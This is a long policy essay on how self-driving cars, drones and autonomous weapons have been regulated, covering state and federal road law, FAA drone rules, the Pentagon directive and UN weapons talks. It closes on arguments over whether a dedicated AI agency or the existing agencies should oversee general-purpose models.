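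Congress has not passed a general law on self-driving cars. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would stop states and cities from banning driverless passenger cars, but a House committee left it out of the large transport bill it approved in the spring. That bill does cover driverless trucks, and would require each manufacturer to prepare a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. In November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the bill, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, wants Congress to create a voluntary national programme that overrides state laws, but also to make safety management systems mandatory, according to a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

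States have been busier, and 43 of them had passed laws on automated vehicles by February 2026. Washington, D.C., deliberately waited. Charles Allen, a council member, told a hearing in July that the city could benefit from being a "second mover" and learning from other cities. His bill would have licensed driverless taxis and taxed them by the mile to fund public transport and support drivers who lost work. A council committee blocked it on 12 November, as Bash (2026) reported in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Waiting let the city see what had gone wrong elsewhere, but it has not yet produced a better law.

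### How safe the cars are

Most of the good evidence on driverless crashes concerns Waymo, which has driven far more miles without a person at the wheel than any other American company. Waymo has published several studies comparing its cars with human drivers, including one done jointly with the insurer Swiss Re.

| Data to | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | About 7 million | Human drivers in the same cities | 85% fewer injury crashes, 57% fewer crashes reported to police |
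| Mid-2024 | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers in the same areas | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | Human drivers in the same four cities | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries |

By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles, and the company estimated that they had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. In the insurance study, Waymo's cars had two injury claims, while human drivers would have been expected to cause about 26 over the same distance, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

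Waymo employees wrote or helped write all these studies, but the crash counts in the 2025 study come from reports that NHTSA requires. Leaving out crashes would violate a federal order, so the counts are more trustworthy than ordinary company figures. The results apply only to Waymo's cars in the places where it has chosen to operate, so they don't show that Tesla's cars are safe or that Waymo's would do as well in snow.

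Deaths are too rare to measure quickly. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, a car that is exactly as dangerous has a chance of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without one. That chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate that researchers at the RAND Corporation used in 2016, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. The software also changes along the way, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so the early miles may provide little evidence about the safety of the final version.

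Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 times that Waymo's cars had illegally passed a stopped school bus. None of them hit a child, so none would have affected the company's injury figures. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that December to correct the software, after school officials and NHTSA raised the problem.

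### Drones

Many drones are not AI systems in any interesting sense. A wedding photographer who flies one by hand is its pilot, and the rules for that flight would be much the same if the drone had no software beyond what keeps it level. (Armed drones come under military rules.)

In 2012, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring drones into the national airspace, but barred it from making new rules for model aircraft flown as a hobby. Cheap quadcopters then became popular, and by 2015 the FAA required their owners to register. A court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in 2017 because it clearly violated the 2012 law. Congress restored registration that December and repealed the exemption in 2018. The FAA could not change the exemption itself because Congress had written it, whereas Nevada's motor vehicle department had been able to fix a bad definition within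 a year.

The FAA's main rule for small drones, Part 107, dates from 2016. It covers non-recreational drones under 55 pounds and originally allowed flights only by day and within the pilot's sight, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). The pilot must pass a test and normally keep the drone below 400 feet. Companies could apply for waivers to fly outside these limits, and in 2021 the agency amended the rule to allow some flights at night and over people.

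Also in 2021, the FAA adopted a rule on remote identification. Most drones that need registration must now broadcast their identity and position by radio, along with the position of the controller or the take-off point. This lets police identify a drone from a distance. The agency had first proposed that drones also send this information over the internet, but dropped the idea after some 53,000 public comments, many about cost, privacy and places without a connection. The FAA delayed enforcement until March 2024, partly because pilots couldn't get the equipment.

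Flight beyond the pilot's sight is closer to an AI question, because nobody is watching where the drone goes. The FAA has approved such flights case by case, and in August 2025 it proposed a general rule, Part 108. The company, instead of an individual pilot, would be mainly responsible, and the drones would largely fly themselves while staff supervised. The rule would cover package delivery, farming and inspection, but DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that the drones could not carry people.

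The most disputed part of the proposal concerns right of way. Drones currently must yield to aircraft with people on board. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to the drone, though not near airports, in the busiest airspace or over the most crowded areas. Private pilots may object that it is hard to yield to something too small to see, while drone companies can reply that their aircraft cannot easily avoid a plane that gives no signal. The FAA reopened public comments on this question in January 2026.

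The FAA also missed a deadline of 1 February 2026 that President Trump had set for its Part 108 rule (DroneXL, 2026). The legal deadline is 7 December. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that checks federal regulations received the final text on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December.

The European Union has sorted drone flights by risk since the end of 2020. A light drone that stays low and within the pilot's sight needs no advance permission. Riskier flights need authorisation, usually after the operator has assessed the danger to people on the ground and in the air. The most dangerous flights need certification much like that of a crewed aircraft. A drone that flies without any chance for a pilot to intervene does not qualify for the least restricted category, however small it is. Sorting by risk stays useful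 longer than a list of technologies, because officials can classify a new kind of drone by what it might hit.

### General-purpose models have no fixed task

The rules for cars and drones that have aged best identify who is responsible, make companies report accidents, and let officials suspend an operator. They depend little on how the software works, so a government could also apply them to developers of general-purpose models. An equivalent of NHTSA's 30-second trigger could require a developer to report any computer break-in or large financial loss in which its AI agent had access to the affected system, before anyone had established whether the agent caused it.

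Suspension would also work for models that a developer runs on its own computers. Cruise could park its whole fleet because it owned every car, and OpenAI could switch off a model it hosts. Nobody can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public.

Certification is much harder to transfer to general-purpose models. A robotaxi permit specifies where the car may drive, and often at what speed and in what weather. Regulators can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same city. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, and counting tasks or conversations is a poor substitute for counting miles. A tester learns almost nothing from ten thousand requests for recipes about how the model will handle one request for help with a cyberattack. Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver has no equivalent for general-purpose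 models, since the same model may work as both a programmer and a tutor.

When a general model runs a product with one job, such as a delivery robot, the road agency can still judge the product by how it behaves. Officials could test the model itself for particular dangers instead of trying to certify everything it does. For example, whether it can break into a well-defended network is a narrow enough question to test objectively, although passing would provide no evidence about dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

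The pace of road regulation is harder for AI policy bodies to copy. Road officials had years to correct their mistakes because companies added cars gradually and one bad decision by a car usually endangered only the people near it. Nevada took two years to repeal its definition of an autonomous vehicle, which would be far too slow for AI models at their present rate of improvement.

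## Military robots

Road agencies could learn from crashes partly because carmakers also want fewer crashes. Armies, by contrast, build weapons to do damage, and an army that fears its rival's faster weapons has a strong motive to build its own before anyone writes rules. For this reason, some people who oppose controls on AI in general make an exception for weapons that choose their own targets.

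In the 2017 Issues in Science and Technology article *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, rejected across-the-board controls on AI research but thought it sensible to pause the development of autonomous weapons until governments agreed on limits. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, had already called for a moratorium on such weapons in 2013, and a 2015 open letter asking the UN to ban them drew more than 20,000 signatures.

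A weapon can kill a child without having any goals, if its software mistakes her for a soldier. The Etzionis doubted that AI would ever turn on people, because machines have no goals of their own, but that offers little reassurance about weapons.

They did not object to military robots as such, and asked whether it is right to send a person to clear mines or drag the wounded out of gunfire when a robot could do it as well. But they wanted a pause on letting machines decide to kill, and admitted that it is exceedingly difficult to define which decisions that would cover.

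### How much a person decides

The Etzionis sorted weapons by what is left for a person to do.

- **A person decides.** Their example is Iron Dome, which defends Israeli towns against rockets. Its radar tracks a rocket and its computer predicts where the rocket will land, but a person has to order the interceptor to fire.
- **A person can override.** The weapon picks a target and fires unless somebody stops it. The Etzionis put a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea in this group.
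- **No person is involved.** They named no example, but one had existed for two decades. Israel's Harpy is a drone that circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal, then dives on the source. Nobody approves the target after launch.

The categories are less distinct than they look. The sentry gun's manufacturer maintained that it could not fire without a soldier's approval, which would put it in the same group as Iron Dome. Even with the Harpy, a person chose the area and knew what kind of target it would attack. A landmine, which contains no software, also kills with nobody involved.

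A person formally in charge may also have little to do. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. In 2024 +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target suggested by an AI system. The Israeli military disputed the account.

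Operators have less time for each decision when they supervise more drones. If one operator supervises 40 drones and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator has an average of 15 seconds for each decision, with no breaks.

Some drones used in the war in Ukraine let the pilot mark a target on a screen and then steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, where jamming would cut the radio link. The pilot has chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack.

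### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense adopted a policy on these weapons in November 2012, before the UN talks began. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and lets them decide what is appropriate for each weapon. People often misread the directive as a ban, or as a rule that a human must approve every shot.

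The directive mainly requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops get them. Some kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

The department revised the directive in January 2023, adding its principles for the ethical use of AI but keeping the same basic approach. The secretary of defense can rewrite it without Congress's approval, although a 2023 law requires him to notify Congress within 30 days of any change.

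Like aircraft certification, the review works for any technique. But the department reviews its own weapons, and outsiders can rarely check how strict the review is.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A contract dispute with Anthropic tested this arrangement. The company supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes.

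Dario Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that frontier models were not reliable enough to run them. He said that Anthropic had offered to help improve their reliability, but that the department had not accepted. Sean Parnell, a department spokesman, replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that it would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

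The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. The terms it published bar using its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and they cite the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. That directive does not require a human to approve each shot, so the restriction is weaker than it may seem.

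Parnell had a point, since voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard when a competitor is ready to take the contract. Both points support a public rule. Amodei's objection would no longer apply once models became reliable enough, but many campaigners would still object to a machine deciding to kill, however accurate it was.

### The UN talks

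Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts took over the talks in 2017 and agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles in 2019.

In November 2023 the members gave the group up to 20 days of meetings over two years. Its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Human Rights Watch, 2024), not to negotiate a treaty. The Dutch chair drafted a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*,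 2026).

On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Reaching agreement meant weakening the text, because the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

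The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and it has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities. The first passed in December 2023 with 152 votes in favor. A second, a year later, created a new forum for discussion and passed 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch reported. The 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, passed 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the official record. It asked the expert group to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, as Computer Weekly noted, and the countries with the most advanced weapons can ignore them.

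### Five days in November

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was the last realistic chance to begin negotiating one on roughly that schedule.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Russia answered that those laws already cover it, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Israel also opposed binding rules, according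 to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the week:

1. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening the working parts of the text were all in square brackets, which mark disputed words. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
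3. On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight it shrank to an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both.
5. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

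Guterres had asked the same conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and its members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse". That seems about right, because the group has a mandate for the first time to produce an instrument instead of elements of one, but either Russia or the United States can still veto it in 2028.

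### The ban on blinding lasers

The same convention, under the same consensus rule, once banned a weapon before any army had used it widely. In October 1995 its members adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the 1980s, and the United States had resisted. By 1995 the danger was concrete, because a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale and the US Army was close to producing a laser that could damage eyes. The United States then changed its position, and the Pentagon cancelled the army's laser.

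Agreement was easier then than it is now, partly because anyone can imagine being blinded. The protocol also bans only lasers designed to permanently blind the naked eye, so armies kept their rangefinders and the lasers that guide bombs, even though these can sometimes damage eyes by accident. Armies gave up little, since a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's face can usually shoot him.

Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions need a crisis, citing the taboo on chemical weapons, which grew largely out of trench warfare in the First World War. Chesterman also cites the treaty protecting the ozone layer as an example of swift action. The laser ban is a further exception, but a small one, because it needed no new institution and required the great powers to give up almost nothing.

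### Definition, verification and military advantage

Autonomy is hard to define because it comes in degrees. The Etzionis observed that all software that uses algorithms has some autonomy, and that many weapons contain such software. One response is to restrict effects or uses instead of techniques. Matthijs Maas, whose book on AI governance Chesterman reviews, doubts that bans on AI techniques can work, since civilians often use the same techniques. Bans on specified harms have a better record, and Maas sees growing support for keeping AI out of nuclear command. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and they did not need a general definition of autonomy to do so.

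The lack of a definition has also become a weaker excuse since the states agreed on one in September. But a definition that everyone accepts may be too narrow to cover the weapons that matter most.

Verification is harder because a drone that waits for a pilot's command may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight. Missiles, by contrast, can be counted. The laser protocol, which has no inspectors, avoided much of this problem by banning use and transfer instead of possession. A protocol on autonomous weapons could do the same, and could also require armies to record who approved each attack, so that investigators could examine the records after a suspicious strike. This would help with armies that care about their reputation but would do little about an army that lies. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 ban on biological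 weapons, which also has no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

The Etzionis proposed a second AI system that watches the weapon and keeps it within limits. It would stop the weapon from attacking schools or dams, for example, or from relying on a single source of intelligence. They argued that only software could react quickly enough if a child ran into the target area. They conceded that the second system would itself need oversight, and suggested further layers with people at the top. This could make a weapon safer if the army using it wants it to be safe, but a foreign inspector would have to trust the overseeing software as well as the weapon's.

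Military advantage is the most serious obstacle. A drone that finds its own target still works when the enemy jams its radio, and one soldier can launch far more of them than a team of pilots could steer. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported in September that countries are already using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Chesterman adds that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them out of sympathy with its cause. Governments that make this exception for Ukraine will find it hard to rule out using such weapons themselves.

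Supporters of a ban can reply that commanders want control too, since a weapon that misjudges targets may kill their own troops or start a fight nobody ordered. But this is mostly an argument for reliability, which each army can pursue without a treaty. Supporters of the weapons also argue that a machine that never panics might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers. Nobody has good public evidence on this from a real war. If they are right, a complete ban would lead to more civilian deaths, which is a reason to start with the narrower rules, such as human review when the target is a person.

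### Whether the early talks achieved anything

The talks on autonomous weapons are close to a textbook case of the Collingridge dilemma. When they began in 2014, few armies had anything like a fully autonomous weapon, and diplomats could have restricted them while giving up fairly little military advantage. Opponents of a ban argued that the technology was too immature to define. Twelve years later the states have a definition, but armies are already using the weapons in several wars.

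But a lack of political will, not ignorance, stopped the talks. The experts had drafted a rule on human review of targets, and two governments had it removed. At the review conference, delegates spent a night arguing over whether to "negotiate" or to "elaborate", and no advance in AI would have helped them choose. Capability did affect political will, because each improvement in the weapons gave the armies that had them more to lose from a ban.

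The consensus rule made obstruction easy but does not fully explain it, since the laser ban passed under the same rule. In a comment on Løvold's article, Paul Hannon wrote that the convention has achieved "nothing of substance since 1995". That is slightly unfair, because its members agreed in 2003 on a protocol on clearing unexploded shells and bombs. But the stronger bans on landmines and cluster bombs came from governments that gave up on the convention and negotiated elsewhere. Observers quoted by Reuters recommend doing the same for autonomous weapons.

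Such a coalition would at least have a definition and a detailed draft to work from, which may be the most useful result of the early talks. Countries signed the landmine treaty 14 months after the October 1996 conference that launched it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

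## One AI body or the existing agencies

Road agencies, aviation authorities and defence ministries wrote nearly all the rules on self-driving cars, drones and military robots, so anyone who wants an AI policy body has to find something these agencies can't do or do badly. In 2014 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested that the agencies lacked people who understood software.

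### Toyota's software

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014) begins with drivers who said their Toyotas had sped up on their own, sometimes with fatal results. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. Some experts suspected the software, and Congress told the Department of Transportation to investigate. NHTSA didn't have the engineers to do so, so it asked NASA. In February 2011, the transport secretary announced that there was no electronic cause.

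Calo argued that NASA cannot interrupt its own work whenever a car's safety is in doubt. NASA's finding on Toyota was also less final than the transportation secretary made it sound, which weakens the objection that borrowing experts worked perfectly well. Its engineers had written that failing to find proof of an electronic fault did not mean that one could not occur. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after hearing from an expert who had examined the company's source code. A permanent staff could have kept investigating after NASA's engineers finished.

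The mistakes in Calo's other examples varied. Nevada's legislators wrote their faulty definition of a self-driving car. The Federal Aviation Administration at first treated drones only as a safety issue and tried to stay out of the privacy debate. The Federal Communications Commission had spent ten years studying radios that choose their own frequencies, which could disrupt emergency services if they malfunctioned. By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have approved surgical robots too quickly by treating them like ordinary keyhole surgery. When a robot fails mid-operation, the surgeons have to continue by hand, and the patient spends longer under anaesthetic.

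He thought these cases had a common source. Robots can injure people, they behave in useful ways that their makers did not foresee, and people respond to them almost as they would to a living thing. An agency that deals with one kind of robot learns only about that kind, so the next agency has to start from scratch.

The novelist Cory Doctorow objected that he could not think of a legal principle that would suit robots but not computers. Calo answered that the law treats physical harm differently. A writer usually cannot sue if a word processor destroys an essay, but someone injured by a drone may well be able to. This is now a weaker reason for an AI body, since the most capable AI systems mostly have no physical form. Unforeseen behaviour is the better reason, and Calo had already noticed it in share-trading software.

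### An adviser without powers

Calo's commission would have started with a handful of engineers working alongside lawyers and policy experts. It would have paid for basic research, advised other agencies and lawmakers at every level, brought companies and academics together, and given courts its opinion in cases about complicated software. It would have had no power to punish anyone. Calo thought it was too early for specific rules about robots, and called a full enforcement agency "deeply inadvisable".

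He therefore agreed with the sceptics that it was too early for rules, but he wanted the institution set up immediately because other agencies were already making decisions about robots and needed its advice that year.

He conceded that existing offices, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could in theory hold the expertise. But he expected this to make less sense as robots became more important, and he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate them.

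*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, predicted that the commission would grow whether or not it should, because commissioners would want larger budgets and more power. It argued that the commission would end up doing to robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power.

Congress gave the nuclear commission the power to license reactors from the start, so the commission is a poor example of an adviser that turned into an enforcer. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, advised Congress from the 1970s until Congress cut off its funding in 1995, and it never regulated anything. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes since 1967 and still cannot make rules. An American agency cannot give itself the power to license or fine, so Calo's commission would have needed a vote in Congress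 to become the enforcer Reason warned about. Its staff might have lobbied for that vote, but Congress might just as easily have abolished the commission.

### Certificates and lawsuits

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2015) proposed a stronger agency that would certify AI systems as safe. It could not ban uncertified systems, but certification would affect how courts handled cases involving AI systems.

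- If a certified system hurts someone, the victim has to prove that a company was negligent in designing, making or operating it.
- If the system has no certificate, the victim does not have to prove fault. Every company that developed, sold or operated it is also liable for the full amount, so the victim can collect from whichever one has money and leave it to recover the others' shares.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of doing $50 million of harm, and victims could prove negligence in one case out of five. Without a certificate its developer can expect to pay $500,000 a year on average, and with one $100,000. It should apply as long as certification costs less than $400,000 a year. In general, a company gains by applying if

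K < p × D × (1 − n)

where K is the yearly cost of certification, p is the yearly chance of harm, D is the damage, and n is the chance that victims could prove negligence.

The incentive is strongest for systems that are likely to do expensive damage, as a regulator would want. It is too weak when the damage would exceed what the company can pay. A firm worth $1 billion that risks causing $100 billion of harm can lose only 1% of that sum. Scherer accepted that if AI poses a catastrophic risk, the government might need to approve each system before sale, as the FDA does with drugs.

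An applicant would first test its system in a closed environment, perhaps with no network connection, and would be exempt from strict liability during these tests. It would then give its source code and results to the agency, which would run its own tests. The agency could limit a certificate to certain settings, and a system approved for cars could get a faster review for aircraft. If all the companies behind a certified system went bankrupt, a public fund would pay the victims.

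Robin Hanson would leave most of this to courts and insurers. Scherer thought courts were good at deciding who should pay for a particular injury but bad at judging a new technology. They have to wait until somebody is hurt, they hear only about the product that caused the injury, and each side can hire an expert to support its case.

A commentator on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, asked how officials could certify a system as safe if even its designers cannot predict what it will do. The commentator also doubted that the threat of lawsuits would influence scattered developers who have no product to sell. The first objection is serious, though it applies in a milder form to aircraft. Inspectors approved the Comet airliner without foreseeing that it would break up in flight. Certification can still be worthwhile if it makes accidents rarer. Scherer allowed for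 failures by keeping negligence suits and the public fund, but neither would be much help after a catastrophe.

Later proposals have taken up parts of his bargain. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have private organisations certify AI models under the state attorney general's authority and give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model state law that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm and bar them from arguing that the AI acted on its own. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that AI does not need its own liability rules and warns that special penalties would favour rich companies over start-ups and charities.

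In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) suggested another answer to the shortage of expertise. Governments would require AI companies to buy regulation from private regulators, which could hire specialists more easily than a ministry can. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield was then affiliated with OpenAI.) The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks before 2008 could shop around for a favourable credit rating. To prevent this, the government would still need some experts of its own who can tell a good test from a bad one.

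### Whether AI is one thing

In 2016 a panel of 17 experts published a report for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* records their consensus that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition (it is not any one thing) and its risks differ greatly from one field to another. They expected each industry to eventually need its own rules.

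Calo, a member of the panel, could join its consensus without giving up his proposal for a commission, because the commission would not have regulated anyone. The panel also shared his worry about ignorant officials. Its first recommendation, in AI100's *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)*, was to build up technical expertise at all levels of government. Officials without it might refuse a promising product, or take a company's word that a dangerous one is safe. They differed mainly over whether to spread the experts across government or put many of them in one place.

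Amitai and Oren Etzioni endorsed the panel's finding in Issues in Science and Technology, but Oren had been on the panel, so this was hardly an independent opinion. They argued that controls on AI research as a whole would hold back software that detects cancer or keeps aircraft from colliding, along with anything dangerous. Even for job losses, which they considered the most urgent problem, they proposed only a temporary commission.

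How much one body could take over depends on what counts as AI policy. Brundage and Bryson sorted existing policies into three kinds. The table's last column adds what an AI policy body could plausibly do about each.

| Kind of policy | What it means | Examples | Possible role for an AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Aimed at AI | Self-driving car rules, AI research grants | Write some of it, coordinate the rest |
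| Indirect | Aimed at something else but affects AI development | Patents, research tax credits, minimum wages | Advise |
| AI-relevant | Has little effect on AI but should take account of it | Schools, health care, city planning | Supply forecasts |

A body that regulated all of AI would end up running patents, taxes and schools, so the panel was right that AI as a whole is too much for one regulator. One body could still advise on all of it. Education officials, for example, were planning for the next 15 to 20 years as if nothing would change, and they needed somebody to tell them what AI might be able to do by then.

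Brundage and Bryson wanted many agencies to have some AI experts, but noted that the government had too few in total. Dividing 30 experts among 15 agencies, for example, would give each agency two, too few to examine a large system. If all 30 worked in one office, they could examine the system but might know little about hospitals or roads. Brundage and Bryson supported Calo's proposal and suggested widening it into a Federal AI and Robotics Commission. They also wanted to make it easier for the government to hire experts quickly and at competitive salaries, as its energy research agency could.

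### The 2023 Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT appeared, three witnesses at a US Senate subcommittee hearing disagreed about whether the government should create a new agency for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted one that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

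Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation," in which governments would regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether there should be an agency for the technology, she replied, "I don't think so." She said existing agencies could deal with real risks straight away and she did not want to slow them down. Senator Chris Coons answered that those agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed.

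The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thought AI posed too many risks and changed too fast for each agency to keep up on its own. He wanted a cabinet-level organisation that would review the safety of AI systems before wide release, monitor them afterwards and recall them if necessary.

Senator Mazie Hirono saw a problem with IBM's approach of regulating AI by its use, because people can use the same model to write a joke or to commit something like election fraud. Regulators who look only at the use have nothing to examine until somebody has chosen one. But she also doubted that anyone could design a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman told her that the scheme was meant for models closer to AGI, which he said might take a long time to reach, and not for the models of 2023.

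The agency Altman proposed was thus meant for strong AI, or something close to it, and he would have let smaller companies and open-source projects operate without a licence. He told another senator that computing power would be the easiest trigger for requiring a licence, but that he would prefer to use dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. In May 2025, when models were much closer to that level, he told a different Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. His change of mind is a reason to be wary of delaying a licensing law until the industry agrees it is time.

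Altman and Montgomery each favoured rules that suited their employer. OpenAI could have afforded a licence more easily than most of its rivals. IBM sold AI to other businesses, so rules on how AI is used would have applied partly to its customers.

### One model with many uses

The Wilson Center's *Governing AI* defended separate rules for each sector, arguing that AI worked only in well-specified problem domains and had less sense of context than a toddler. That was a fair description of most systems in use when the AI100 panel met, but not of today's leading models, which move between fields within a single conversation.

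Suppose a hospital, a law firm and a software company all use the same model. The panel's objection still holds for the uses. A wrong dose, an invented court case and a security flaw in a program are different kinds of failure, and people who know medicine, law and software are best placed to spot them. But all three customers share the model itself, which one company trains and updates. A law on such models also doesn't need a general definition of AI, since legislators can specify which models or developers it covers.

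The panel described a similar problem in 2016. It noted that programmers build modern software from ready-made components that suit many applications. The panel thought it was impractical to hold every component's maker to the standards of the most critical use, but unwise to allow unchecked components into critical systems. A general-purpose model is this kind of component on a very large scale.

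A simple calculation shows when a shared tester saves money. Suppose N agencies each have to check an AI system. Part of the work, costing A, is the same for all of them, and another part, costing B, is specific to each field. If every agency does everything itself, the total cost is N × (A + B). If one body does the common part once, the total is A + N × B, which saves

(N − 1) × A

As an invented example, suppose eight agencies each oversee AI in their own field. When AI systems were narrow, each agency might have spent $0.2 million on work common to all eight and $3 million on work specific to its field. Doing the common work once would have cut the total from $25.6 million to $24.2 million, which would hardly justify a new institution. For a general-purpose model, much of the work is the same whichever agency does it, such as checking whether the model deceives its users or whether strangers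 can get it to ignore its restrictions. If the common work costs $3 million and the specific work costs each agency $1 million, sharing cuts the total from $32 million to $11 million. Someone could therefore reasonably have agreed with the panel in 2016 and want a shared body now.

If agencies share a single tester and it misses a flaw, they all miss it, whereas one of eight separate teams might have caught it. Agencies that use the shared results should therefore keep enough staff to question them.

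Some dangers also fall outside every sector. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by what its maker intends it for, so a general chatbot that nobody markets for diagnosis can mostly escape the agency's rules, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. A model that can help someone break into a computer network may not fall under any product regulator. Arbel, Tokson and Lin observe in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments increasingly want to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its applications.

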